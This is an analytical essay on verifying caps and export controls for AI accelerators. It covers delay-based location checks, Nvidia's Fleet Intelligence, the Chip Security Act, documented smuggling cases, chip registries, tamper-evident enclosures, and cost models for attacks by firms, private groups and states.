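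*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) covers a related problem in tests of GPU benchmarks. They linked each published figure to its raw readings by hashes, so that any later change to the record would show. They checked the calculations themselves with a random test. If C is the claimed product of two matrices A and B, the checker picks a random list of numbers, x, and compares A(Bx) with Cx. For matrices with n rows, this takes on the order of n² steps instead of n³. A wrong product passes k such tests with probability at most 2^-k, which is 0.4% for eight tests.

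Alpay and Başaran also introduced errors that recurred identically on every run. Comparing runs did not reveal them, but checking the results against the underlying mathematics did. An adversary who knew the random test's numbers in advance could still get a half-wrong result past four identical checkers at once. Alpay and Başaran fixed this by deriving the random numbers from the claimed result, so the adversary must commit to an answer before learning the test.

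These checks have limited use for a compute cap. They can show that a chip did the work its owner declared, but a cheating owner aims to leave work out, and a correct answer to one calculation is no evidence about unreported ones. Alpay and Başaran also rely on a hardware root of trust to defend against attackers with privileged control of the machine.

A count of the chips is more useful because it gives an upper bound on computation that doesn't depend on a meter. If inspectors know that a site has 1,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 2×10^15 FLOP per second, they can calculate that it needs at least 58 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, whatever its counters show.

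### Keeping time

Petrie and Aarne include accurate timekeeping among their design goals because some guarantees depend on it, such as licences that expire on a date, firmware updates at fixed intervals, and the rule that outside data must be at least three months old. If an owner could make a chip's clock run at a tenth of its proper speed, a 30-day licence would last 300 days.

A chip can get the time from a trusted server by sending it a nonce and receiving a signed reply that contains the nonce and the current time, T. The server must have written T after the chip sent the nonce and before the reply arrived. So if the round trip took r seconds, the true time when the reply arrives is between T and T + r. The chip's owner can delay the reply, but that lengthens the round trip, and the chip can refuse any reply that takes more than, say, one second.

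This assumes the chip measures r correctly. The oscillator that drives its clock therefore belongs inside the enclosure, where the owner cannot slow it down. An ordinary quartz oscillator drifts by a few seconds a day, which hardly matters for a licence that lasts weeks. A chip without a battery has to request the time again whenever it starts.

Licences that grant a number of operations avoid most of this trouble, because a slow clock doesn't add to the allowance.

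### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to spoof, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The leading alternative measures how long the chip takes to answer a message.

1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known position, sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
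2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key registered for that chip.
4. It calculates the greatest distance from which the answer could have come.

The last step uses the formula

d ≤ v × (t − s) ÷ 2

where d is the distance, v is the speed of the signal, t is the round trip and s is the shortest time in which anyone could produce the signature. Dividing by two allows for the journey in each direction.

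Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds and s is zero. No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the responder is within 1,500 km. If the signal travels through glass fibre, at about 200,000 kilometres per second, the limit falls to 1,000 km. Radio links carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, so a verifier that suspects a well-funded state should use 1,500 km.

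Signing time makes the distance estimate less precise. Suppose an honest chip is 400 km away by fibre and takes 6 ms to sign, so its reply arrives after 10 ms. A verifier who subtracted those 6 ms would place the chip within 400 km. But a responder that signs in 1 ms would have 9 ms left for travel and could be 900 km away. The verifier can safely subtract only the shortest time in which anyone could sign, which may be close to zero.

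The method works well over long distances. Hainan, China's southern island province, is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur. Even at the full speed of light, a round trip between them takes nearly 13 ms, so a chip that answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 ms cannot be in Hainan. If it answers in 15 ms, the verifier can exclude Hainan only by assuming the signal travelled through fibre.

The method is much weaker near a border. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, and light covers the round trip in 1 ms. Network equipment and signing can easily take longer.

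Landmarks therefore have to be near the data centres they check. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. For a fleet of 100,000 chips, that is $25 to $125 per chip each year. Transformer adds that a demonstration on H100s used servers from Google's cloud service, so using existing infrastructure might cost less.

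With several landmarks, the chip must be where all their circles overlap, which narrows the area. This still gives a region rather than an address, so the method is less intrusive, but a verifier can't use it to tell apart two warehouses in the same city.

### Added delay and the answering key

Delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. An owner who has moved a chip to a forbidden country can't hide the move by interfering with the connection, because making the chip seem nearer would require a signal that travels faster than light.

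A slow answer proves very little, because the network may be congested or the signal may have taken a detour. The verifier can try again, since one fast answer is enough to pass. If each of an honest chip's replies has an independent 10% chance of arriving within the time limit, the chance that at least one of 50 does is 99.5%. A chip that is too far away will fail however many times it is tested. Repeating the test therefore reduces false alarms without making it easier to cheat.

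The method measures the distance to whatever device holds the key used to answer. If someone extracted the key and put it on an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer would pass every test while the chip worked elsewhere. The method therefore locates the chip only if nobody can separate the key from it. A key fused into the accelerator's die is harder to separate from the chip than one in a separate module on the circuit board.

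Putting a computer without the key near the landmark doesn't help, because it has to forward each challenge to the real chip and wait for the answer. Timed challenges therefore limit the relay problem in ordinary attestation, where a compliant chip on another continent could answer for a noncompliant one. Another chip within the circle could still answer, so the landmark has to accept only answers made with the key registered for the chip being checked.

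It also matters who times the exchange. When the landmark does, the owner can only lengthen the delay, because no signal travels faster than light. If a program on the owner's server does the timing and reports the result, that protection is lost, because the owner might make the reported delay shorter than the real one.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already sells chips that can take part in such a test. In December 2025 it presented Fleet Intelligence, a service that lets customers monitor their GPUs. Before the location feature's release, TRT World described it as optional software that customers would install themselves. The software would use the GPUs' confidential-computing functions and estimate a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers.

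The service became generally available in May 2026, free of charge, for Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. A small program on the customer's server sends the readings to Nvidia's cloud, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI. They will have to use it to verify which chips they have and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia said the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and promised to check customers' sites after delivery as well. For comparison, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

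The design of the measurement matters more than the number of chips. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese report based on an article in The Register, describes how the software collects power use, temperature, hardware status and network delay. The system signs these data with the GPU's certified key and sends them to Nvidia. If the customer's own server measures the delay, the signature protects the figure on its way to Nvidia but doesn't show that it was right. If Nvidia's servers measure it instead, the customer can't make the chip seem nearer than it is.

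The readings also all depend on Nvidia, which makes the GPU, certifies its key, writes the monitoring software and runs the servers that receive the data. To a government that suspects Nvidia, agreement between temperature, power and delay readings would be worth about as much as the thirty extra meters. Nvidia's site visits add a different kind of evidence about customers, but they don't help that government either.

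### The Chip Security Act

US Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips (Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version on 26 March 2026. In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered similar text as an addition to the annual defence bill. It would give the department up to a year and let it choose among several mechanisms:

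- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic attestations by a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for
- "ping-based location verification" through a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

"Attestation" here means a company's declaration about chips under its control, with no cryptographic evidence from the chips themselves. The term has a different meaning in computer security.

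Under Huizenga's text, the final rule could require companies to notify the department whenever a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location, including when there is evidence that someone has tried to disable, spoof or mislead it. The department would also have to estimate, within two years of enactment, the cost of defeating each stronger method on a large scale. Such an estimate would also be useful for compute caps.

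The Act does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (which would disable a chip outside an approved area), or location features that need physical changes to hardware. It wouldn't apply to chips in the United States, and the department could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met. The Act would therefore produce evidence about where exported chips are, but it wouldn't cap what they do.

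Checking that evidence would take staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. If 100,000 chips reported daily and an average of 0.1% failed a check, those ten people would have to investigate about 100 failures a day, on top of writing regulations and processing licences. The system would need to repeat each test automatically before raising an alarm.

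Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the deadlines because stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after enactment, and also points out that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about audits is consistent with experience in nuclear inspection.

By 4 December 2026 the Act was close to passing but not yet law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the final defence bill, and the last committee chairman who needed to approve this did so on 3 December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the attached bills had changed very little and that the full text could appear within days. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. If the president signed it in December 2026 with the June deadlines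 intact, the first requirement would be due by December 2027.

### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025 it and other industry groups had asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips and co-sponsors the Act, gives a different account. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

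Nvidia's conduct is better evidence than this private conversation. The company requires some of its customers to verify their chips' locations, so it can hardly consider the task impossible. Two unnamed sources said in 2025 that Alphabet uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

The criticism that location checks are untested is fairer. Alphabet tracks chips that it owns, and Nvidia's first users installed its software by choice, so neither system tests the checks against an owner with a strong reason to defeat them, such as a smuggler. The Act's supporters have good evidence only that the method works with cooperative owners.

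In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded in *Tracking AI Chips* that pinging, the landmark method, was the cheapest option, Infobae reports, citing MIT Technology Review. According to the same coverage, it is also the hardest to evade. That combination is plausible because one landmark can test thousands of chips a day, while an auditor has to travel to each site.

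Opponents also argue that tracking would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that location features could create weaknesses in systems that depend on the chips, including those of American allies. Some critics compare the Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies that the bill explicitly forbids such backdoors.

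A ban on deliberate backdoors doesn't prevent accidental flaws, and a program that sends readings from a customer's server to an outside company gives attackers one more thing to target. But a timed signature only needs to reveal to the landmark that a certain key is active and roughly how far away it is. The chip doesn't have to send any of the data it is processing. The security objection is stronger against broad monitoring software than against the timing test.

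### True locations and forbidden users

A chip can be where its export licence requires and still work for someone who isn't allowed to buy it. The Standard reports that some Chinese companies rent computing power from overseas data centres with Nvidia chips. A location check will pass because the location is true. A separate bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals. A compute cap that depends only on location has the same gap, since a landmark can't detect who is using the chip or how much work it has done.

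The Chip Security Act does not stop a chip from working if it turns up in the wrong country, either. Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before going online.

If a regulator renewed those licences only after receiving a fast enough reply signed with the chip's registered key, a chip that left the approved area would stop working when its current licence ran out. As with attestation, a longer licence would let a diverted chip do more work, while a shorter one would leave an honest owner more exposed to outages.

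## Physical reinstallation: chips moved, removed or refitted

A chip that needs regular licences stops working when its last one expires, even if it has been moved, as long as the licence check is still attached to it. If the check is in a guarantee processor and the owner separates that processor from its accelerator, the processor can go on measuring, signing and renewing its licence correctly while the accelerator runs without any limit in another building.

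Physical reinstallation means moving, removing or refitting a chip, its enclosure or its monitor so that the control no longer covers the intended chip. A proof of the guarantee processor's design cannot rule this out, because the processor still works as designed. Reinstallation usually breaks coverage, one of the six conditions for a working cap.

| What happens | Condition that fails | What would reveal it |
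|---|---|---|
| The owner moves a sealed unit to another site | Inputs: the recorded location is false | A timed challenge, or a count at the old site |
| Someone takes a chip out of its enclosure | Coverage | Damage to the enclosure, or silence from its sensors |
| Someone separates a monitor from its accelerator | Coverage | A failed check between the two parts, or power use that the monitors' reports don't explain |
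| Someone replaces the enclosure with a copy | Coverage | A fingerprint that differs from the one on record |
| Someone diverts a chip before the control is in place | Coverage, which never began | A comparison of chips made with chips registered |

Moving a sealed unit weakens a cap on operations the least, because the meter moves with the chip and keeps counting. But it defeats a restriction on where the chip may be used unless someone checks the location again. It also takes the unit away from inspectors, so the owner can tamper with the enclosure without risking an inspection.

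A monitor that has been separated from its accelerator can be hard to notice, because it can correctly report that it has measured no work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using sensors such as power meters to check whether the declared computation adds up to the total expected for a data centre. If 1,000 H100s draw 700 kilowatts and the monitors account for only 900 of them, the other 70 kilowatts are unexplained. This comparison can't detect the 100 missing accelerators if the owner has moved them to another site.

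If someone diverts a chip before the control is in place, there is no broken seal, because the chip never had one. Only factory and shipping records can show that the chip exists.

### Evidence from smuggling cases

Moving whole servers is by far the best documented of these problems. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. An inspector who visited before the chips were shipped would have seen genuine chips installed in a real data centre.

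The largest American prosecution concerns servers made by Super Micro, which is not a defendant. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2026, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The defendants allegedly used thousands of non-working replicas with false labels to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and to try to deceive the Commerce Department. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the auditors counted 2,107 servers. One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in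 scheme to divert AI servers*. Another has pleaded not guilty, and the third is still at large.

The Justice Department gives no number of chips, but prices in another case allow a rough estimate. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of hardware to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) cites a purchase order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. The servers went to Kuala Lumpur and then, prosecutors say, all went on to China. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,800 eight-GPU servers, or 14,500 GPUs. If the diverted servers were newer models at twice the price, the total would be about 7,000 GPUs. Either figure is close to the 10,000 chips that could reach 10^25 FLOP in about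 a month. The estimate also roughly fits the range that the researcher Erich Grunewald gave Transformer for smuggled shipments, from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

Some of the reported totals include hardware that never arrived. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. But KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports the prosecutor's statement that officers kept about $100 million worth from leaving. According to court documents cited by The Wire China, one of Hsu's orders was for 300 circuit boards holding 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, worth $55.6 million. In Florida, prosecutors allege that four people exported 400 older A100s to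 China. Officers stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 separate H200s (the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025)).

If the allegations are accurate, people can move thousands of accelerators across borders with false paperwork, and counting labelled boxes may not reveal it. The cases can't show how common this is, because they include only schemes that were discovered.

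They also provide no evidence about how well sealed enclosures or paired components would work, since none of the servers had them. With these protections, a smuggler might have found the chips unsaleable once their licences expired, or might have paid engineers to remove the controls. A GPU in Lui's alleged order cost about $35,000, so if opening each enclosure cost $50,000, as in the earlier example, the cost of a chip would more than double. That might make smuggling unprofitable, but a government that wanted the chips for its own programme could still decide to pay.

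### Identities and a registry

A serial-number sticker is easy to move to another device, but the private key that Nvidia fuses into an H100 is much harder to transfer. An inspector who knew the matching public key could connect to the server, send it a nonce and check the signature, which a replica could not produce. The inspector would have to isolate the server from the network so that a genuine chip elsewhere couldn't sign the nonce instead. If every server in a warehouse were a replica, testing one would be enough. If one in ten were, 29 random tests would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

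These tests need a registry that lists every chip with its public key, enclosure, monitor, approved site and current status. In 2024 CNAS wrote that exporters and Commerce Department officials had no reliable way to know who possessed AI chips after export. Some of the chips had keys, but nobody had a complete list of keys and holders to check them against.

Control of the list matters most under a treaty, because a state that could edit it might add a decoy or delete a diverted chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the devices' manufacture publish its own table of the devices' public keys. Outsiders could then compare the tables, so no single party could alter the list unnoticed, although all the monitors might still have missed the same hidden production run.

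The registry can also serve as a balance sheet:

chips made = chips in service + chips in storage or transit + chips retired

If the right-hand side is smaller than the left, the difference is the number of missing chips. This works only if the left-hand side is correct, and that figure usually comes from the factory. Suppose a factory gets 50 working chips from each wafer, the silicon disc they are cut from, but reports only 49. It could then divert 2,000 chips for every 2,000 wafers, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 145 days. Monitors would therefore have to start counting at the wafer, before the chips are put in enclosures or sold.

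Once a chip is in service, the "all OK" signals that Petrie and Aarne propose would keep its registry entry current. Each signal should respond to a new nonce, as an attestation report does. If chips sent these signals daily, the registry's operator would know within a day that a chip had stopped sending them. Someone would still have to check in person whether the chip had failed, lost its connection or been removed from its enclosure.

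### Pairing a monitor with its accelerator

Cryptographic pairing makes the monitor and the accelerator check each other, which shows that they are still together, as registering them separately does not. When a technician installs the monitor, the registry signs a certificate that contains both parts' public keys. At each power-on, and every few seconds afterwards, each part sends the other a nonce and checks the signed answer against the certificate. If someone fits a different accelerator, the monitor receives a signature from the wrong key and stops issuing reports.

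A monitor that checks its accelerator reveals when the two have been separated, but it doesn't stop the original accelerator from working. To prevent that, the accelerator must also be unable to run without the right monitor, which requires circuits or firmware inside the accelerator that its owner cannot bypass. An outside company can build a monitor that checks the accelerator, but it needs the chip designer's help to make the accelerator check the monitor.

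Pairing also shows only that the two keys are in contact. An accelerator could answer every nonce correctly while receiving its work through another connection, so all of its work must still pass through the monitor.

### Binding identity to the enclosure

An enclosure PUF (physical unclonable function) derives the device's key from random variation in the enclosure's wall, so a chip taken out of the enclosure can no longer sign under its registered identity. A copy of the enclosure has different variation and produces a key that isn't in the registry.

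The enclosure's wall gives protection only from the moment somebody first measures it. If a factory worker had already put a decoy chip inside, the wall would protect the decoy, and the real accelerator would be outside and unrestricted. Witnesses therefore need to watch the enclosure being closed. Petrie and colleagues want the supply chain for enclosures and guarantee processors secured and monitored to the satisfaction of every party that relies on them.

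### Firmware that only an intact unit can decrypt

A chip that loses its identity can still compute. Encrypting the accelerator's firmware with the enclosure's key would stop the chip from computing once the unit is opened, because it would have no firmware to run.

But as Petrie and Aarne object, one leaked copy of the readable firmware could free every chip. If 200 of the manufacturer's employees had access and each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of leaking the firmware, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% in the first year and 63% over five years. These numbers are invented, but the risk would accumulate because accelerators stay in use for years and a leak cannot be undone.

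Encrypting a separate copy for each chip doesn't answer the objection, because every copy decrypts to the same firmware.

Frequent firmware updates would help only if circuits in the accelerator itself enforced them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor require a new version every three months, which would soon make a leaked copy out of date. But the guarantee processor does the blocking, and an owner who removes the accelerator leaves that processor behind, so old firmware would still run on the removed chip.

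Another reply is to encrypt something that differs from chip to chip. Petrie and Aarne mention tuned coefficients, which are settings the accelerator needs to work properly. If the manufacturer finds these by testing each chip, a leaked set would unlock only one chip. However, an owner who obtained the tuning procedure could repeat the tests on every chip, so a single leak of the procedure could unlock them all.

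The best response is to change the chip so that permanent start-up code on the die rejects any firmware that comes without proof from the intact enclosure. The leaked copy would then not be enough. The owner would also have to alter each chip's start-up circuits, so removing the cap from 10,000 chips would take 10,000 delicate operations. This assumes that the start-up code has no flaw common to all the chips. The protection would also no longer come from keeping the firmware secret. A designer who can change the die might do better to add circuits that permanently disable the chip instead.

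The objection therefore seems decisive against binding firmware on today's chips if the adversary is a state, but not if the adversary is a smuggler with no contacts at the manufacturer. It is much weaker for a new die.

### Integrated and retrofitted controls

A control on the accelerator's own die can't be unplugged, and it stays with the chip when someone removes the chip from its enclosure or ships it abroad. Petrie and Aarne point out that it also makes early diversion harder, because the factory prints the control and the accelerator from the same mask, the stencil for a chip's circuits, so there is no stock of finished accelerators without the control. If the factory activated the control in a later step, though, someone could divert chips before then.

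If monitors are retrofitted, there is always a stock of chips without them. If a manufacturer made 100,000 accelerators a year and each went without a monitor for its first two weeks, about 3,800 would be unmonitored at any time. Together, those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 75 days. Petrie and Aarne accept that retrofits may need additional supply-chain security for this reason.

Retrofits are attractive partly because their parts are easy to change. One candidate is the module that manages a server, which in some designs plugs in and can be replaced without replacing the main circuit board. A regulator could install its own version quickly, but the owner could reverse the change just as fast. An enclosure around the whole server would make the swap detectable, and two-way pairing would make it useless. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says suitable tamper-proof server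 enclosures still need to be designed and manufactured.

An integrated control can't be added to accelerators already in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes external devices as potentially the best way to make existing hardware verifiable. That is probably right for a data centre with regular inspections, but external devices would be a poor choice for equipment that inspectors seldom see. Petrie and colleagues concede that, even with their own design, it is very difficult to prevent anyone from swapping out the chip in a military system during a conflict.

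### Repair and re-enrolment

All these defences flag missing or unfamiliar parts, but technicians replace about 14 accelerators a day in the example fleet of 100,000. A regulator that treated each replacement as cheating would accuse honest owners every day.

Accepting every reported failure would be worse. Suppose the true annual failure rate is 5% and the owner reports 6%. The owner can then remove 1,000 working chips a year, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 289 days. A regulator could not easily dispute the reported rate, since heavy use or poor cooling might explain it.

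The regulator therefore needs a recorded procedure for retiring a chip and enrolling its replacement. A workable version might run as follows.

1. The operator reports the failure, and the registry suspends the chip's key so that it receives no more licences.
2. The operator sets the failed unit aside with its enclosure closed and installs a sealed spare.
3. At the next visit, an inspector confirms that the failed unit is the one in the registry.
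4. The inspector watches its destruction or sends it to an approved workshop.
5. If the workshop repairs the chip, it gets a new enclosure, a new pairing certificate and a new entry linked to the old one.

With weekly visits, about 96 failed units would be waiting each time. Inspectors may have difficulty confirming their identity, because a dead chip may be unable to sign anything. An owner could buy a broken chip of the same model, hand it over and keep the working one. The registry would therefore also need a physical record, such as photographs of microscopic marks on each die, like the IAEA's records of its metal seals.

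The workshop has to be able to open an enclosure, work on the chip and return it to service with a clean record, which is what a cheating owner would like to do. Anyone who controlled the key that signs pairing certificates could pair genuine monitors with decoys throughout the fleet. That would be a class break in the registry, even if the chips had no flaws. The risk would be lower if one organisation repaired the chip, another closed and measured the enclosure, and the registry required signatures from both before it enrolled the unit. But all three organisations would then have to remain careful while handling thousands of repairs a year.

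Refusing to repair chips outside the registry is a weak sanction. Nvidia says it gives no service or support to diverted systems, according to the Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). But at a 5% annual failure rate, about 81% of diverted chips would still work after four years without repairs.

The regulator could avoid most of the trouble with workshops by banning re-enrolment and destroying every failed unit. If half of the 5,000 units that fail each year were repairable and each cost $35,000 to replace, this would cost owners about $88 million a year, or 2.5% of the fleet's purchase price, before subtracting the repair costs they would avoid. The expense might be worthwhile for a strict international cap, because no one would have the authority to return an opened chip to service.

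## How much assurance different rules need

The strength a control needs depends on who might attack it, who holds the chips, and whether the rule requires evidence of past use or requires the chip to stop working. A ban on repairing opened chips costs the owners in the example fleet about $88 million a year, which is hard to justify if a fine alone would deter them from cheating.

### Firms, private groups and states

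Ansari sorts adversaries by what they can do to a chip. One group, commercial firms, wants to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. These firms mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, or disguise their work so that a monitor misclassifies it. Secure boot, signed firmware and a hardware root of trust can in principle stop attacks on the chip's code, and the H100 already has some form of each.

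Well-resourced groups outside government can also attack chips physically with commercially available equipment, if they work in a country that doesn't stop them. Ansari expects them to attack selected chips rather than whole fleets. He doubts that Petrie's off-switch would resist them well, because 40,000 transistors per security block seems barely enough once designers add the protections that payment cards need. If that number were doubled, all the blocks together would still use only 1% of an H100's transistors, so the extra power and design work may matter more than the extra transistors.

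States have laboratories that can read or alter individual circuits, and Ansari doesn't expect any chip to withstand them. He therefore sets two standards. Evading the control should cost firms and private groups more than complying with it. An attack by a state should leave evidence that somebody can find later through inspection, laboratory examination of chips or inconsistencies in a registry.

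O'Gara and colleagues instead classify attackers by how much they spend and how much they mind being caught. A state could belong in any of their categories. Ansari's standard doesn't suit a state that is ready to leave a treaty openly.

### Whether a trace is enough to deter a state

Ansari's argument assumes that attacks on single chips don't scale, that somebody finds the traces, and that discovery has consequences.

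He gives no cost figures for the first of these. The claim is persuasive for attacks that take hours of lab work on each chip. It doesn't apply to a class break, and it is little reassurance when a few compromised devices are enough to defeat the rule, as with a cap on cluster size.

Finding traces of tampering depends on access and on seals without secret defects, and experience with nuclear seals gives reasons to doubt both. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, suggest that each device log when it is switched on and off, as an additional trace. At the next inspection, the owner would have to explain any period when the device was off. This would make it harder to secretly shut down a chip to tamper with it.

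The effect of discovery depends heavily on timing. Suppose a violation is worth G to a state, discovery would cost it L, and the chance of discovery is p. If discovery comes early enough to deny the state its gain, cheating pays only if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

With a 90% chance of discovery, a penalty worth about 11% of the gain is enough to deter the state. But if inspectors discover the violation only after the state has trained its model, the state keeps the gain, G, whether or not it is caught. The penalty then has to exceed G ÷ p, or 111% of the gain, which is ten times as large for the same seals and the same chance of discovery.

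Aarne and Petrie assume that other states can deter detectable attacks by retaliating. That assumption is a political judgement, and better enclosures would do little to make it true.

### Compromise at the factory

Tamper-evident enclosures don't protect against a compromised supply chain, because an attacker doesn't have to open a chip that left the factory with a hidden weakness. This is the threat from states that worries Ansari more.

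Aarne and Petrie propose close oversight of production. Representatives of each major bloc would be present in the factories, and some machines would make only the approved design unless the overseers authorised a change. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. About one finished device in a thousand would then undergo much more thorough tests, some including detailed imaging. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 10,000, the chance would be over 99.99%.

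They also want each customer to receive a random selection of devices. Suppose a buyer arranges for 1,000 of 100,000 devices to be compromised, then buys 10,000 of the 100,000. About 100 of the devices they receive would be compromised, and together those would need nearly eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Neither measure helps much if every device contains the same hidden circuit and the laboratory fails to recognise it. Aarne and Petrie think even imperfect oversight would probably keep production from being the weakest link. That is plausible for a new guarantee processor made under joint supervision, but less so for today's accelerators, because no treaty body supervises the factories that make them.

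### What an attack might cost

An invented example can show which costs matter. Suppose it costs $50 million to develop a way of removing a cap and $5,000 to apply it to each chip. For 50,000 chips, the total is

$50 million + 50,000 × $5,000 = $300 million

At $30,000 each, the chips cost $1.5 billion, so the attack adds a fifth to that cost. This result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Case | Chips freed | Cost of the attack | Share of the freed chips' price |
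|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 50,000 | $300 million | 20% |
| Fewer chips | 1,000 | $55 million | 183% |
| Each chip costs $50,000 to free | 50,000 | $2.55 billion | 170% |
| Half the attempts destroy the chip | 50,000 | $2.05 billion | 137% |
| Class break with no cost per chip | 50,000 | $50 million | 3% |

The original $300 million would deter a firm that could comply more cheaply. If compliance added 5% to its costs, a firm would be unlikely to pay an extra 20% and risk prosecution to avoid it. A private group that wanted 1,000 unrestricted chips would have to pay almost three times the normal price.

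It would probably not deter a state that considered the model important to its security. Ansari's comparison with the cost of compliance also does not work well for an absolute cap. A developer that wants to exceed such a cap has no legal way to do so, so it will compare the $300 million with the value of the forbidden model.

A self-destruct mechanism that works only half the time raises the attacker's cost nearly sevenfold, mainly because they have to buy another 50,000 chips. That is almost as effective as making each chip ten times as expensive to open. By contrast, if 50 compromised devices were enough to connect separate clusters, defeating a cap on cluster size would cost little more than the initial $50 million.

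### A domestic rule

A reporting threshold like the one in the EU's AI Act needs only proof of past compute use, because developers may exceed it as long as they report it to the regulator. The chips belong to companies subject to courts that can demand records and impose fines, so the hardware doesn't have to stop developers from exceeding the threshold.

Cloud companies' billing records already contain much of what a regulator needs, including chip type, hours used, network layout and power drawn. At the speed in the running example, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the threshold, without examining the customer's code or data. A customer could divide a run among several companies, so the regulator would need verified identities and a way to combine the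 totals.

Software can also identify AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites a test in which it did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. However, nobody has systematically tested this method against developers who disguise their work.

Cloud records don't cover chips that a developer owns and runs itself. For those chips, signed totals from existing counters, firmware attestation and occasional audits should be enough, as long as the penalty for a false report is larger than the benefit. A secure enclosure around every chip would be hard to justify. Even if legislators turned the threshold into a cap, a court could order a company to stop a training run.

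### An export control

The exporting country's courts may be unable to reach the foreign buyers who own exported chips. If a buyer passes the chips to a forbidden customer, evidence of the diversion does not stop that customer from using them. Export controls therefore need current evidence of where the chips are and a way to prevent their use if they disappear. CNAS (2024) considers operating licences useful when an owner has acquired a chip in breach of export controls or a user refuses legally required verification.

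A registry, timed location checks and unannounced counts are probably enough for a buyer that cooperates and keeps its chips in place. They would provide the kind of evidence the Chip Security Act is meant to produce. But tamper evidence does little to deter a smuggler, because no inspector is likely to see the chip again. An export control therefore needs tamper response more than a domestic rule does, or at least tamper resistance strong enough to make smuggling unprofitable. Expiring licences and self-disabling enclosures might be enough against a commercial smuggler, but perhaps not against a state customer with its own laboratory.

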